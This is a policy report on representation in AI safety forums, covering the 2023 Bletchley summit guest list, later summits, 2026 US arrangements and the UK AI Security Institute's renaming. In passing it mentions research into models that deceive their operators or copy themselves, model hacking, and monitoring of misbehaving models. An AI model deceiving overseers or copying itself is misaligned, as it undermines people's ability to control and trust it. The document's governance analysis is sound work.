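People are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, review studies that identify two important features of a fair process: people have a chance to be heard, and decision-makers show that they have considered people's needs. In one of these studies, explaining to participants how an algorithm divided goods between them did not make it seem fairer. Letting groups discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may have realised that the original division was the best one.

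Those participants discussed their own shares, whereas a worker whose union federation has one seat on a national board is much further from the decision and may never hear of it. There is some demand for such seats. In a TUC poll reported by DIGIT, 50% of the public favoured giving workers and unions an equal say with business over AI's future, and 17% were against. But people who want a say may still not accept the outcome. Rose cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the government introduced digital tools for public participation. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and contained Covid-19 unusually well in 2020, so participation may explain only part of the rise.

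A more practical benefit of giving these groups seats is that they can help with enforcement. Unions have representatives in workplaces who can tell a regulator when an employer ignores a rule, and devolved governments can write safety conditions into hospital contracts. A charity can publicise a breach but usually has to learn of it from someone inside the organisation.

Companies have their own reasons to like the acceptance argument. Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, says that public involvement will ease anxiety about AI and increase its adoption. Anyone who thinks adoption is already too fast will see that as a reason to distrust the argument. Wielinga and Buijsman avoid the problem by arguing that developers owe people a hearing as equals, whether or not it improves the outcome.

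### Members, causes and electorates

Unions can identify the people they represent. The TUC's *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) claims a "representational mandate" from its member unions, whose members elect their leaders. These elections make union leaders accountable to members, but not to people without a vote, such as patients or workers who lost their jobs to AI and left the union.

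Many charities and rights groups have no members, and their boards choose their own successors. But they can speak for people who are unable to organise. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) gives the example of prisoners awaiting trial, when a court might use AI to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. A group that defends prisoners' rights can represent them even though they never elected it. Its claim to a seat is based more on its knowledge and independence than on a mandate.

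Devolved governments are elected, and their case for a seat rests on how the UK divides power. In a Scottish Parliament debate in June 2023, Scotland's innovation minister, Richard Lochhead, listed laws that could be used to regulate AI, including those on data protection, employment and medical devices. He said the UK government controlled most of them, Futurescot reported. Yet the Scottish government is responsible for the hospitals and schools that use AI. NHS Forth Valley, for example, was working on an AI system to cut the time taken to detect skin cancer to under 25 minutes. If such a system missed cancers, Scottish hospitals would have to find and treat the patients, even though the UK government is responsible for the rules on medical devices.

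Lochhead wrote to the UK government in April and again on 18 June. In the second letter, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Lochhead proposed that the four nations meet before the global AI summit the prime minister had just announced, and offered to host them in Edinburgh. The request was modest, seeking discussion but no veto or transfer of powers. The UK government later left the devolved governments out of the summit.

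Scottish voters already elect members of the UK Parliament, so one objection is that a seat for their devolved government would represent them twice. But the devolved government runs hospitals, which those members do not, so it can explain what a safety rule would require of hospital staff. The case for a seat is therefore strong where a forum's advice affects public services and weak where the forum only checks whether a model can design a weapon. Devolved politicians also have their own interests. Lochhead's party, for example, wants Scottish independence and gains from any sign that Scotland needs its own voice. A devolved government may also have no minister to fill its seat, as in June 2023, when Northern Ireland had none in office.

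### Delay, representation and the agenda

Each new board member takes up time, and each one with a veto can block a decision. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of agreeing to a proposal, independently of the others. If the vote must be unanimous, a board of eight will pass the proposal about 66% of the time and a board of twelve about 54%. Under majority voting, either board will almost always pass it. Real members influence one another, but the voting rule still matters more than the number of seats. A board can also plan next year's tests slowly and leave urgent incidents to a few officials.

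Participation also takes time, and Himmelreich argues that its demands on resources lead to injustices. Arnstein found residents who attended three to five meetings a week without knowing that they could claim babysitting and transport expenses. People with spare time and money can keep attending for longer.

Those who take part may not be typical of those they speak for. A 1968 federal study that Arnstein summarises found that participants in the poverty programmes came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed, the young or the poorest. The usual reply is that nobody elected the professors and executives on AI panels either, which is true, but adding another unrepresentative group does not make a board representative. A government can at least publish whom each member answers to, and fill some seats with citizens chosen by lot.

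Some safety researchers may worry more about the agenda. Discussing biased hiring software leaves less time for engineered pandemics, and members tend to raise problems their constituents have already experienced. Towers, giving the trade union view in a Royal Academy of Engineering blog, said that immediate risks must not be overlooked in favour of future ones. A board with several members who think this way could well neglect rare catastrophes.

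In reply, *Brainrot* (2026) argues that corporate initiatives and technical publications already skew the agenda, which overlooks harms such as addiction and the loss of skills. Union members' concerns are also broader than the objection assumes. When the GMB union surveyed members about AI, its summary listed the technology's unknown and uncontrolled nature first, misuse and poor governance second, and jobs third. "Uncontrolled" mostly meant that people could not see or direct how systems worked, rather than that AI might escape its developers, but the concern still gives those members common ground with people who fear loss of control. A charter that names the dangers a board must examine would protect the agenda better than keeping unions out.

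### Conflicts of interest

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that many special interests besides industry could sway a central AI regulator, and uses this as an argument against having one. On an advisory board, the problem is smaller, since members can disclose their interests and step aside from particular decisions.

Money from AI companies is harder to deal with. If a company paid for a union's training centre or a charity's research, the recipient might soften its criticism without being asked, because its staff would know which programmes depended on the grant. The argument that these groups would counterbalance the companies would then fail, since the company would have its own seat and some influence over another.

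*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls for governments, foundations and "responsible corporate actors" to provide sustained, independent funding for civil-society groups. Corporate funding could compromise that independence, as could government grants when a group's job is to watch the government. Foundations also have their own causes. A pooled fund would help if no single donor could withdraw a group's money. It would also help to require members to publish their funding and take no part in decisions about a funder's models.

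### Participation as decoration

Some of the harshest criticism of participation comes from people who favour it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which organisers use people's involvement to make a project look fair while exploiting them or ignoring their views.

- **Work.** People improve AI systems by labelling images or solving the puzzles that prove they are human, often without pay or consent.
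- **Consultation.** Organisers ask for views during a short project. Where a city requires workshops before it grants a permit, experts may hold them and disregard what people say.
- **Justice.** Organisers and communities form long partnerships and share what they know. Sloane and colleagues doubt that this can be done well inside companies that need to sell one product everywhere.

Participation without influence can be worse than none, because it lets a forum claim support it does not have. Arnstein describes officials who asked residents to sign a proposal for a neighbourhood service centre. The centre turned out only to refer people to the same distant agencies as before, which now refused to see anyone without a slip from the centre. A union that expects this treatment may do better to refuse the seat and criticise from outside.

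Arnstein also found that partnership worked when the community was organised and its leaders answered to it, and when it had money to pay those leaders and the power to hire and fire its own technical advisers. Philadelphia came close to meeting these conditions. When the city asked community leaders to endorse a funding application of more than 400 pages, they threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to review the application and rewrote its section on participation. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month and the power to hold back plans until the two sides settled their differences. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the programme shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate.

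### Twelve seats on a testing board

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* proposes choosing participants by their legitimacy, by the harm they might suffer and by their capacity to carry out a decision. The table uses the last two criteria and adds expertise. For each criterion, it shows one reasonable way to fill a hypothetical British board of twelve that advises on which tests frontier models should undergo before release and what to do about the results.

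| Group | Expertise | Affected interests | Power to implement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Independent researchers | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Security agencies | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| UK departments and regulators | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cloud computing companies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Devolved governments | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Unions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Civil-society groups | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Residents chosen by lot | 0 | 3 | 0 |

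Under the expertise rule, most seats go to people who can design and run tests. Civil society keeps one seat, for a non-profit with its own technical staff, while unions and devolved governments get none. This result depends on what counts as expertise, which the national security framing influences. If the board also tested how models perform in hospitals, a nurse or a health union's safety officer would count as an expert.

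The affected-interests rule excludes everyone who could run a test. Applying it also requires a limit on whose interests count. The UK has less than 1% of the world's population, so if everyone whom a model might affect counted equally, the British would not be entitled to one of the twelve seats. The table therefore counts only UK residents. About 16% of them live in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the three devolved governments would share roughly two seats.

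Under the power-to-implement rule, seats go to those who would have to act on a bad result. Developers can fix or withhold a model, cloud companies can stop running it, and regulators can warn its users. Each devolved government gets its own seat because each runs a separate health service, so these governments have a stronger claim as service providers than as representatives of the people AI affects. Unions and civil-society groups lose all their seats, though unions could argue for one if a remedy depended on staff refusing to use a tool. The main weakness of this board is that its members would bear the consequences of any serious finding, which gives them a reason to prefer tests that reveal few problems.

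The government could instead divide the work as the nuclear risk analyst Chauncey Starr suggested, with experts running the tests and a board drawn mainly from affected groups advising on how much risk to accept. Or it could combine the three rules and use each to fill four of the twelve seats. The other eight members, if they agreed, could then outvote the four chosen for affected interests. Philadelphia's residents were also in the minority, but they had a budget and could block a plan.

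## The record of who was invited, 2023 to 2026

The best documented AI safety forum is the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government published the guest list, two of the organisers answered MPs' questions within a week, and many groups that were left out protested in writing.

### The Bletchley guest list

The official list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries besides the host. All of them are governments or organisations.

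| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | University of Oxford, Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND Corporation |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Nvidia, Palantir, techUK |
| Governments | 27 | United States, China, Kenya |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO, Council of Europe |

The list includes no trade union, consumer group or devolved government. It also does not include the International Labour Organization, the UN agency in which unions and employers vote alongside governments, although two other UN agencies attended.

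Industry had 40 entries, a third of the total, and half of those organisations had their headquarters in the US, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The academic and civil-society group was slightly larger, with 46 entries, but it did less to balance the companies than its size suggests. At least 17 of the entries were universities or parts of universities, including three from Oxford. The group also included the research arm of the AI company Cohere, an Abu Dhabi government laboratory that builds its own models, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. The agency's chair, Matt Clifford, was also the prime minister's representative for the summit.

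The government also sorted in the other direction, listing Apollo Research, a small group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, under industry. Even so, organisations that mainly defend people affected by AI, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Democracy and Technology, were a small minority of the guests.

### The protest from outside

On 30 October, the day before the government published its list, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC coordinated the letter with Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data and AI. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Liberty and Consumers International among the signatories.

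Several British unions also signed the letter, including Unite, Unison and Prospect, as did federations from abroad. The largest of these, the International Trade Union Confederation, has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Few of those members can have known about the letter, but the figure shows how many people had no organisation representing them at Bletchley.

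The signatories objected to the summit's subject as well as its guest list. They thought it focused too much on the remote "existential risks" of frontier systems, and that the corporations that built those systems were now trying to shape the rules. Their examples of harm were people being fired by an algorithm and loan applicants being profiled by postcode. They asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to such harms, at the summit and in the work that followed.

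The government had already explained the short list in early October, when Clifford wrote that there would be around 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The places would be split roughly equally among ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society.

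A small venue explains why the list was short, but not why it had three entries from Oxford and none from a union. The limit on numbers was also somewhat flexible, since the final list had 120 entries.

Ministers and officials maintained that civil society had been present. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technology, told MPs that reporters had "massively oversold" the division between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about extinction. He said the guests did not all belong to one group or the other (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

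The list supports Mian on this point. It included the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which both warn of extinction, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla signed the protest letter, but AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation were on the guest list. The letter's complaint that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited" is therefore more accurate than the claim in some coverage that the government had shut civil society out. The stronger claim is true of unions. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table", and nothing on the list contradicts her.

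Groups without a place at the summit could still take part in the preparations. Ministers and officials gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand, according to the statement in UK Parliament. Mian mentioned events with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK, all of which also attended the summit. The creative industries had several roundtables, which count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. When the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked why the sector had no place at the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, replied that it lasted only two days and had to focus on frontier AI.

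The agenda was wider than the protesters feared. Clifford told MPs that the organisers counted bias as a safety risk, and that one of the roundtables opened with a demonstration of such bias. Researchers had varied the cues a model received about a user's social class, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the cues suggested the user was working class. The people discussing this result included company executives, ministers and academics, but nobody from a union.

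### A smaller room on the second day

The second day of the summit had a separate invitation list, though most descriptions treat the summit as one event. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the day split into two meetings. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. Sunak chaired the other, which dealt with security cooperation and was open only to "like-minded" countries and nine AI developers.

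The countries were the G7 members, plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Seven of the companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer. The organisers added Mistral, a French company that releases its models openly, and Elon Musk's AI company. According to Clifford's description, neither of the day's meetings had places for civil society.

Sunak's meeting produced the most practical result of the summit. The nine companies agreed that governments, including their national security agencies, could test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Clifford acknowledged that a company could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

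Clifford gave two reasons for leaving China out. Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets, so the two sides had little to agree about. The tests would also be intrusive, and countries that had long cooperated on security were better placed to arrange them. Both reasons are sensible, but neither applies to a British union or charity. A hospital union could not have helped design a test for bioweapons, but it might have asked what would happen if a model failed one, which the agreement did not specify.

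The organisers used different rules for the standing bodies that came out of the summit. For an international report on the science of AI safety, they asked each of the 28 countries to nominate experts without big commercial interests, so industry had no seat of its own. The advisory board of the British task force that became the AI Safety Institute included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The intelligence services therefore had a place at the institute more than a year before the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

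### "AI is not a devolved matter"

Richard Lochhead, the Scottish innovation minister, asked in June 2023 for the four nations to meet before the summit. In the autumn he wrote to Donelan again, saying he was "deeply disappointed" that the Scottish government would not be there, according to Holyrood's *Richard Lochhead ‘deeply disappointed’ after Scottish Government is left out*. He argued that Scotland led in several areas of AI and had published a national AI strategy before the UK had. The Herald also quoted him as writing that Welsh and Northern Irish colleagues were disappointed too.

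The dispute reached the House of Commons on 9 November. Richard Thomson, an MP from the Scottish National Party, said the UK government seemed to have taken active steps to keep the devolved administrations out, and asked for an assurance that it would not do so again. Donelan, who had met the Scottish and Welsh ministers a few days before the summit, did not give one. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan replied that "AI is not a devolved matter" and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland, and repeated the answer when another Scottish MP, Deidre Brock, returned to the subject.

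Donelan's reply was about constitutional powers. She did not argue that the talks were too secret for Scottish ministers or that the ministers lacked expertise. She could have given the same answer about a summit on jobs or consumer rights, so the security framing does not seem to have kept the ministers out.

That answer was also incomplete. Only the UK government can sign an international declaration for the whole country, but it can choose whom to bring in its delegation. Before Brexit, Scottish ministers, including Lochhead, went to European fisheries talks with UK ministers, though fishing, unlike AI, was a devolved matter. Donelan promised in her own statement that day that AI could save lives in the NHS and tailor education to every child. The devolved governments run both services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Ireland, which has about as many people as Scotland, attended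 Bletchley as a state.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Clifford said the hosts of later summits would decide whether to concentrate on safety too. The summits became broader, but still only governments and international bodies could sign their declarations.

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in May 2024, as a minister reported in the House of Commons' *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The declaration from the leaders' session names the European Union and ten countries, the same ten that met in Sunak's security session at Bletchley. Ministers from a larger group of countries and the EU issued a separate statement. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments, promising to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. Unions, charities and devolved governments had no document to sign at Seoul.

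France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and featured work and the environment prominently on the programme. The final statement lists civil society, researchers and companies from more than 100 countries among the participants. Governments and international bodies signed it, but Britain and the US refused. One of the British government's complaints was that the text did not adequately address national security. A host that broadens the subject may therefore gain participants but lose the signatures of governments that see AI mainly as a security problem. India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026.

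Attending a meeting of several thousand people also gives less access to decision-makers than attending a meeting of 100. A union official at a large summit may speak on a panel that no minister hears, while anyone at a Bletchley roundtable sat with the people who would decide. The later summits let more groups speak, but there is little reason to think that each group got closer to the drafting of the declaration.

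### The United Nations

The UN has set up two bodies with different kinds of members. One of them, the Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 researchers who serve as individuals, so no company or union can hold a seat. According to Finlay, all 193 member states support the resolution that created the panel. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026.

The Global Dialogue on AI, which met in Geneva the following week, is a discussion among governments to which other groups also contribute. Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That gave a non-governmental organisation some control over the discussion of safety, which no such group had in Sunak's session at Bletchley.

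However, large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its partners include both companies and charities. Its prominence in Geneva is evidence that non-governmental bodies could lead sessions, but weaker evidence that critics of the industry could. Finlay, who had a part in running the Dialogue, also wrote before it began, and so described the hopes for the meeting rather than its results. The same article contrasts Geneva with the G7 summit of June 2026, which was arranged for heads of state and technology executives.

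Industry has also had access to the UN Security Council. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that the company would slow down and that frontier AI needed national and international standards, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

### Washington in autumn 2026

The US set up three arrangements within a few weeks of each other, and none of them gives a seat to unions or civil society.

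#### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Four were chief executives: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

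The accord asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks those controls and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone else.

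Outsiders could take part only through the auditor or the board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the text does not specify who chooses the auditors, what standards they should apply, or any penalties. A company could appoint an auditor whom unions and consumer groups trust, or one unknown outside the company.

The accord mentions the public as a group to be reassured. The signatories wrote that the four steps would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026) summarized the day's events less deferentially in the subtitle of *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

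The companies gained something valuable from taking part. They had complained that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, prevented them from coordinating on safety. The accord has them meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Austin interprets this as a soft waiver from antitrust law that the administration could withdraw if it disliked what they agreed.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of that law and protects consumers, attended the signing. The next morning he revealed that the commission had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. The companies had reason to fear an official who was there, so companies do not necessarily control a forum just because it has no outsiders.

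#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the Super Intelligence Force with Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, but the Fortune report and Trump's post mention only the first four.

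In his post, which Townhall reproduced, Trump tells the force to deal with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, and consumer, public interest and religious groups. He does not mention unions, but he does not bar them either, and an official could treat a union as a public interest group. Kupor's presence makes the omission more noticeable, because the personnel office sets employment policy for federal staff and so represents the employer.

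The post also does not specify what engagement involves. The force could hold hearings, publish the submissions it receives and answer them, or just hold a few private meetings. Its report is due by about 1 February 2027, which leaves little time for an elaborate consultation.

#### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the third arrangement themselves. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the plan with the other two companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

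The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), adds that the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

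The planned authority would certify independent auditors, in addition to its work on testing and incident reporting. This could fill the gap in the White House Accord over who decides which auditors are qualified. It would also mean that a body funded by the companies certifies the people who inspect them.

Its membership is undecided. The people discussed for senior posts include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the venture capitalist David Friedberg and two former White House technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were discussed as possible scientific advisers. The companies had not yet contacted some of these people. None of them comes from a union or a consumer organisation, though Barnes and Christiano could provide some independent technical judgement.

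Industry may be divided over the seats, and a company-only forum can exclude some companies. The founders did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to take part in the first round of evaluations, and some people in the industry feared that the authority would write standards that kept competitors out.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles brought leading figures in AI together at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation ran further confidential discussions, which led to a set of principles that the king presented at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

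The principles cover much more than the American arrangements. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that they address work, education, the environment and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens, as well as caution with frontier AI. The Bletchley protesters wanted similar subjects discussed in 2023. Hassabis said at the palace that deep questions about AI "cannot be left to technologists alone". Yet the participants named in the two reports come mainly from companies, investors and the engineering profession, and neither report mentions a union or a campaign group.

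The principles are not meant to shape regulation, so less was at stake than in a forum that writes rules. The next British initiative may matter more, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the UK's G20 presidency to form a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation. The British government also appointed a security adviser to its AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

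### The forums side by side

In the table, "no signature" means a group could not sign the final text, even if some of its members attended. "None named" means the organisers' announcements and the press reports cited above do not mention the group. The last column does not apply to the American forums.

| Forum | Declared purpose | Who decides | Industry | Civil society | Unions | Devolved governments |
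|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Shared understanding of frontier AI risks | 28 governments and the EU | 40 organisations attended | Attended, in a group of 46 with universities | None | None |
| Bletchley security session, 2023 | Testing for extreme risks | Ten governments and nine companies | Nine companies | None | None | None |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Governments | 16 companies signed commitments | No signature | No signature | No signature |
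| Paris summit, 2025 | AI for the public good, including work and the environment | Governments and international bodies | Attended | Attended, no signature | No signature | No signature |
| Delhi summit, 2026 | AI's social and economic impact | Governments and international bodies | Attended | Attended, no signature | No signature | No signature |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | Assessing the evidence | 40 researchers | No seat as such | No seat as such | No seat as such | No seat as such |
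| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | International discussion of AI governance | Governments | Took part | Took part and co-led a session | None named | None named |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Safe development and public trust | The president and six companies | Six signatories | None | None | – |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | American leadership and protection of Americans | Four senior officials, who report to the president | Consulted | Consulted | None named | – |
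| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Standards for testing, incidents and auditors | Three companies | Founders | None named | None named | – |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | AI that serves human dignity | Participants in confidential talks | Took part | None named | None named | None named |

### Were the security forums more closed?

The two parts of the Bletchley summit offer the most useful comparison because they had the same host and venue and took place in the same week. Civil-society groups attended the general discussion, which covered bias and election interference as well as weapons. The organisers admitted only companies and some of the governments to the narrower discussion of testing for national security risks. This is fairly good evidence that a focus on security leads organisers to invite fewer participants.

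This comparison is limited because the second meeting also had a different purpose, which was to get commitments from the companies that build frontier models. Organisers who want commitments will naturally invite the people who can make them, whatever the subject. Companies were the only signatories from outside government to both the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord. Evidence from a security meeting held for discussion, or from a meeting about jobs where organisers asked companies for commitments, would help separate the two explanations.

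Among the other forums, those with the clearest security frame, Sunak's session and the Super Intelligence Force, gave no seat to unions or civil society, though the force is supposed to consult some groups. A broader frame seems to allow open membership but not ensure it. Paris and Geneva brought in civil society, but the Dumfries House talks did not visibly do so, and the Federal Reserve's task force on jobs has no union member.

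Who hosts a meeting probably affects who is invited as much as the national security framing does. The UN has for decades had rules for admitting non-governmental organisations to its meetings, whereas a president can choose the guests for a White House lunch. All three American arrangements also date from one autumn under one administration. Trump wanted light regulation and a fast race with China, and might have left unions out of a task force whatever it was called.

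Unions did poorly under almost every frame. No forum in the table gave them a vote or included them as signatories, and Bletchley left them out of a general discussion that included bias and the effects of AI on society. Changing the frame is therefore not a reliable way to get unions seats. For the devolved governments, the obstacle at Bletchley was the UK government's view of its own powers, which a change of frame would not have altered.

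### Influence beyond the guest list

The Bletchley guest list gives Liverpool John Moores University and Google one line each, though only Google could agree to let governments test its models. The list also does not record who spoke, and Clifford declined to discuss individual contributions to the closed sessions.

The demonstration about working-class users shows that absent groups can still have their concerns discussed. The Bletchley declaration also covers human rights, fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias, which were among the protesters' main concerns. The civil-society guests may have argued for those words, the protest or the earlier consultations may have had some effect, or governments may have included them anyway. Choosing between these explanations would require successive drafts of the declaration and a record of who proposed each change.

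Companies can also influence policy without a seat on an official body. If the reports about the stalled executive order are right, Zuckerberg and Huang helped stop the creation of a public regulator by speaking out against it. Their opposition would not appear on any attendance list, yet it may have affected American AI policy more than anything the two signed at the White House.

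## What changed when governments recast AI safety as security

If framing affects policy, an institution should behave differently after its framing changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a good test of this because it kept its chair and its main task of testing frontier models when the government renamed it in February 2025. The US renamed its own institute four months later and gave a different reason, so comparing the two helps to separate the influence of security concerns from that of the desire for growth.

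### The old remit and the new one

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for the institute's early tests. In May 2025, three months after the renaming, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk, along with research on solutions. Most of the 2023 areas have a counterpart in the later agenda.

| Test area in 2023 | Closest match in May 2025 |
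|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities: help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation and weapons | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts: psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, trust in institutions | Human influence, societal resilience |
| System safety and security: whether safeguards withstand attack | Safeguard analysis, under research on solutions |
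| Loss of control: models that deceive their operators or copy themselves | Autonomous systems |

The shift to security most clearly reduced attention to bias and discrimination and increased attention to criminal misuse. Criminal misuse got its own team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The UK government announced the institute's partnership with defence scientists at the same time, which also suggests a greater focus on security.

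The 2023 document had already put both safety and security in scope, and argued that only governments could test for national security risks because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Freedom of speech was not one of the four areas, so when the government announced that the institute would not focus on it, the government ruled out work the institute had not planned to do.

The institute gained no new powers when it was renamed. In 2023 the government said that the institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, notes that the institute still cannot make a company disclose anything, change a model or withhold one, and that ministers created it without legislation. Kyle was therefore able to narrow its remit in a speech in Munich.

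### "Won't change"

Kyle said on the day of the renaming that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to the UK Parliament, he claimed that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that it had focused on security from the start.

The government's earlier promises contradict the stronger claim. At the launch, the UK government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute's next director, Beaumont (2025), also described a change, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

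Critics of the renaming wanted different things. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* gives a fuller version of the response by Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Birtwistle accepted that governments must deal with national security risks and praised fast action on crime, but thought the institute might now concentrate on a much narrower set of dangers. He said that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, still needed study, and that it was unclear whether the government had any plan for the harms it had dropped.

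Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more concerned about the quality of the security work. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of the UK institute investigating the risks of using frontier models in defence, but warned that superficial tests would give unready systems a "clean chit" and called for evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms, The Independent reported. By contrast, Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that even the old institute had concentrated too much on risk, and wanted one that spread good practice in using AI.

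In July 2026 the UK government broke up the department whose other programmes, according to Kyle, dealt with bias. Its *Machinery of Government changes* moves the institute and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, and online safety and disinformation to the culture department. It does not mention work on bias in AI. That work may have continued somewhere, but the document still did not answer Birtwistle's question about the plan.

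### What the institute published

AISI's blog is a rough test of both Kyle's claim and the critics' fears. It lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from March 2025 to October 2026. The table sorts them by main subject, based on their titles and summaries. Some posts fit more than one row, so small differences mean little.

| Main subject | Before renaming | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
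| Misuse: cyberattacks, weapons, crime and ways around safeguards | 2 | 20 |
| Loss of control: misbehaving models, and how to monitor and restrain them | 1 | 18 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Testing methods and tools | 8 | 11 |
| Partnerships, strategy and general reports | 12 | 15 |
| **Total** | **25** | **72** |

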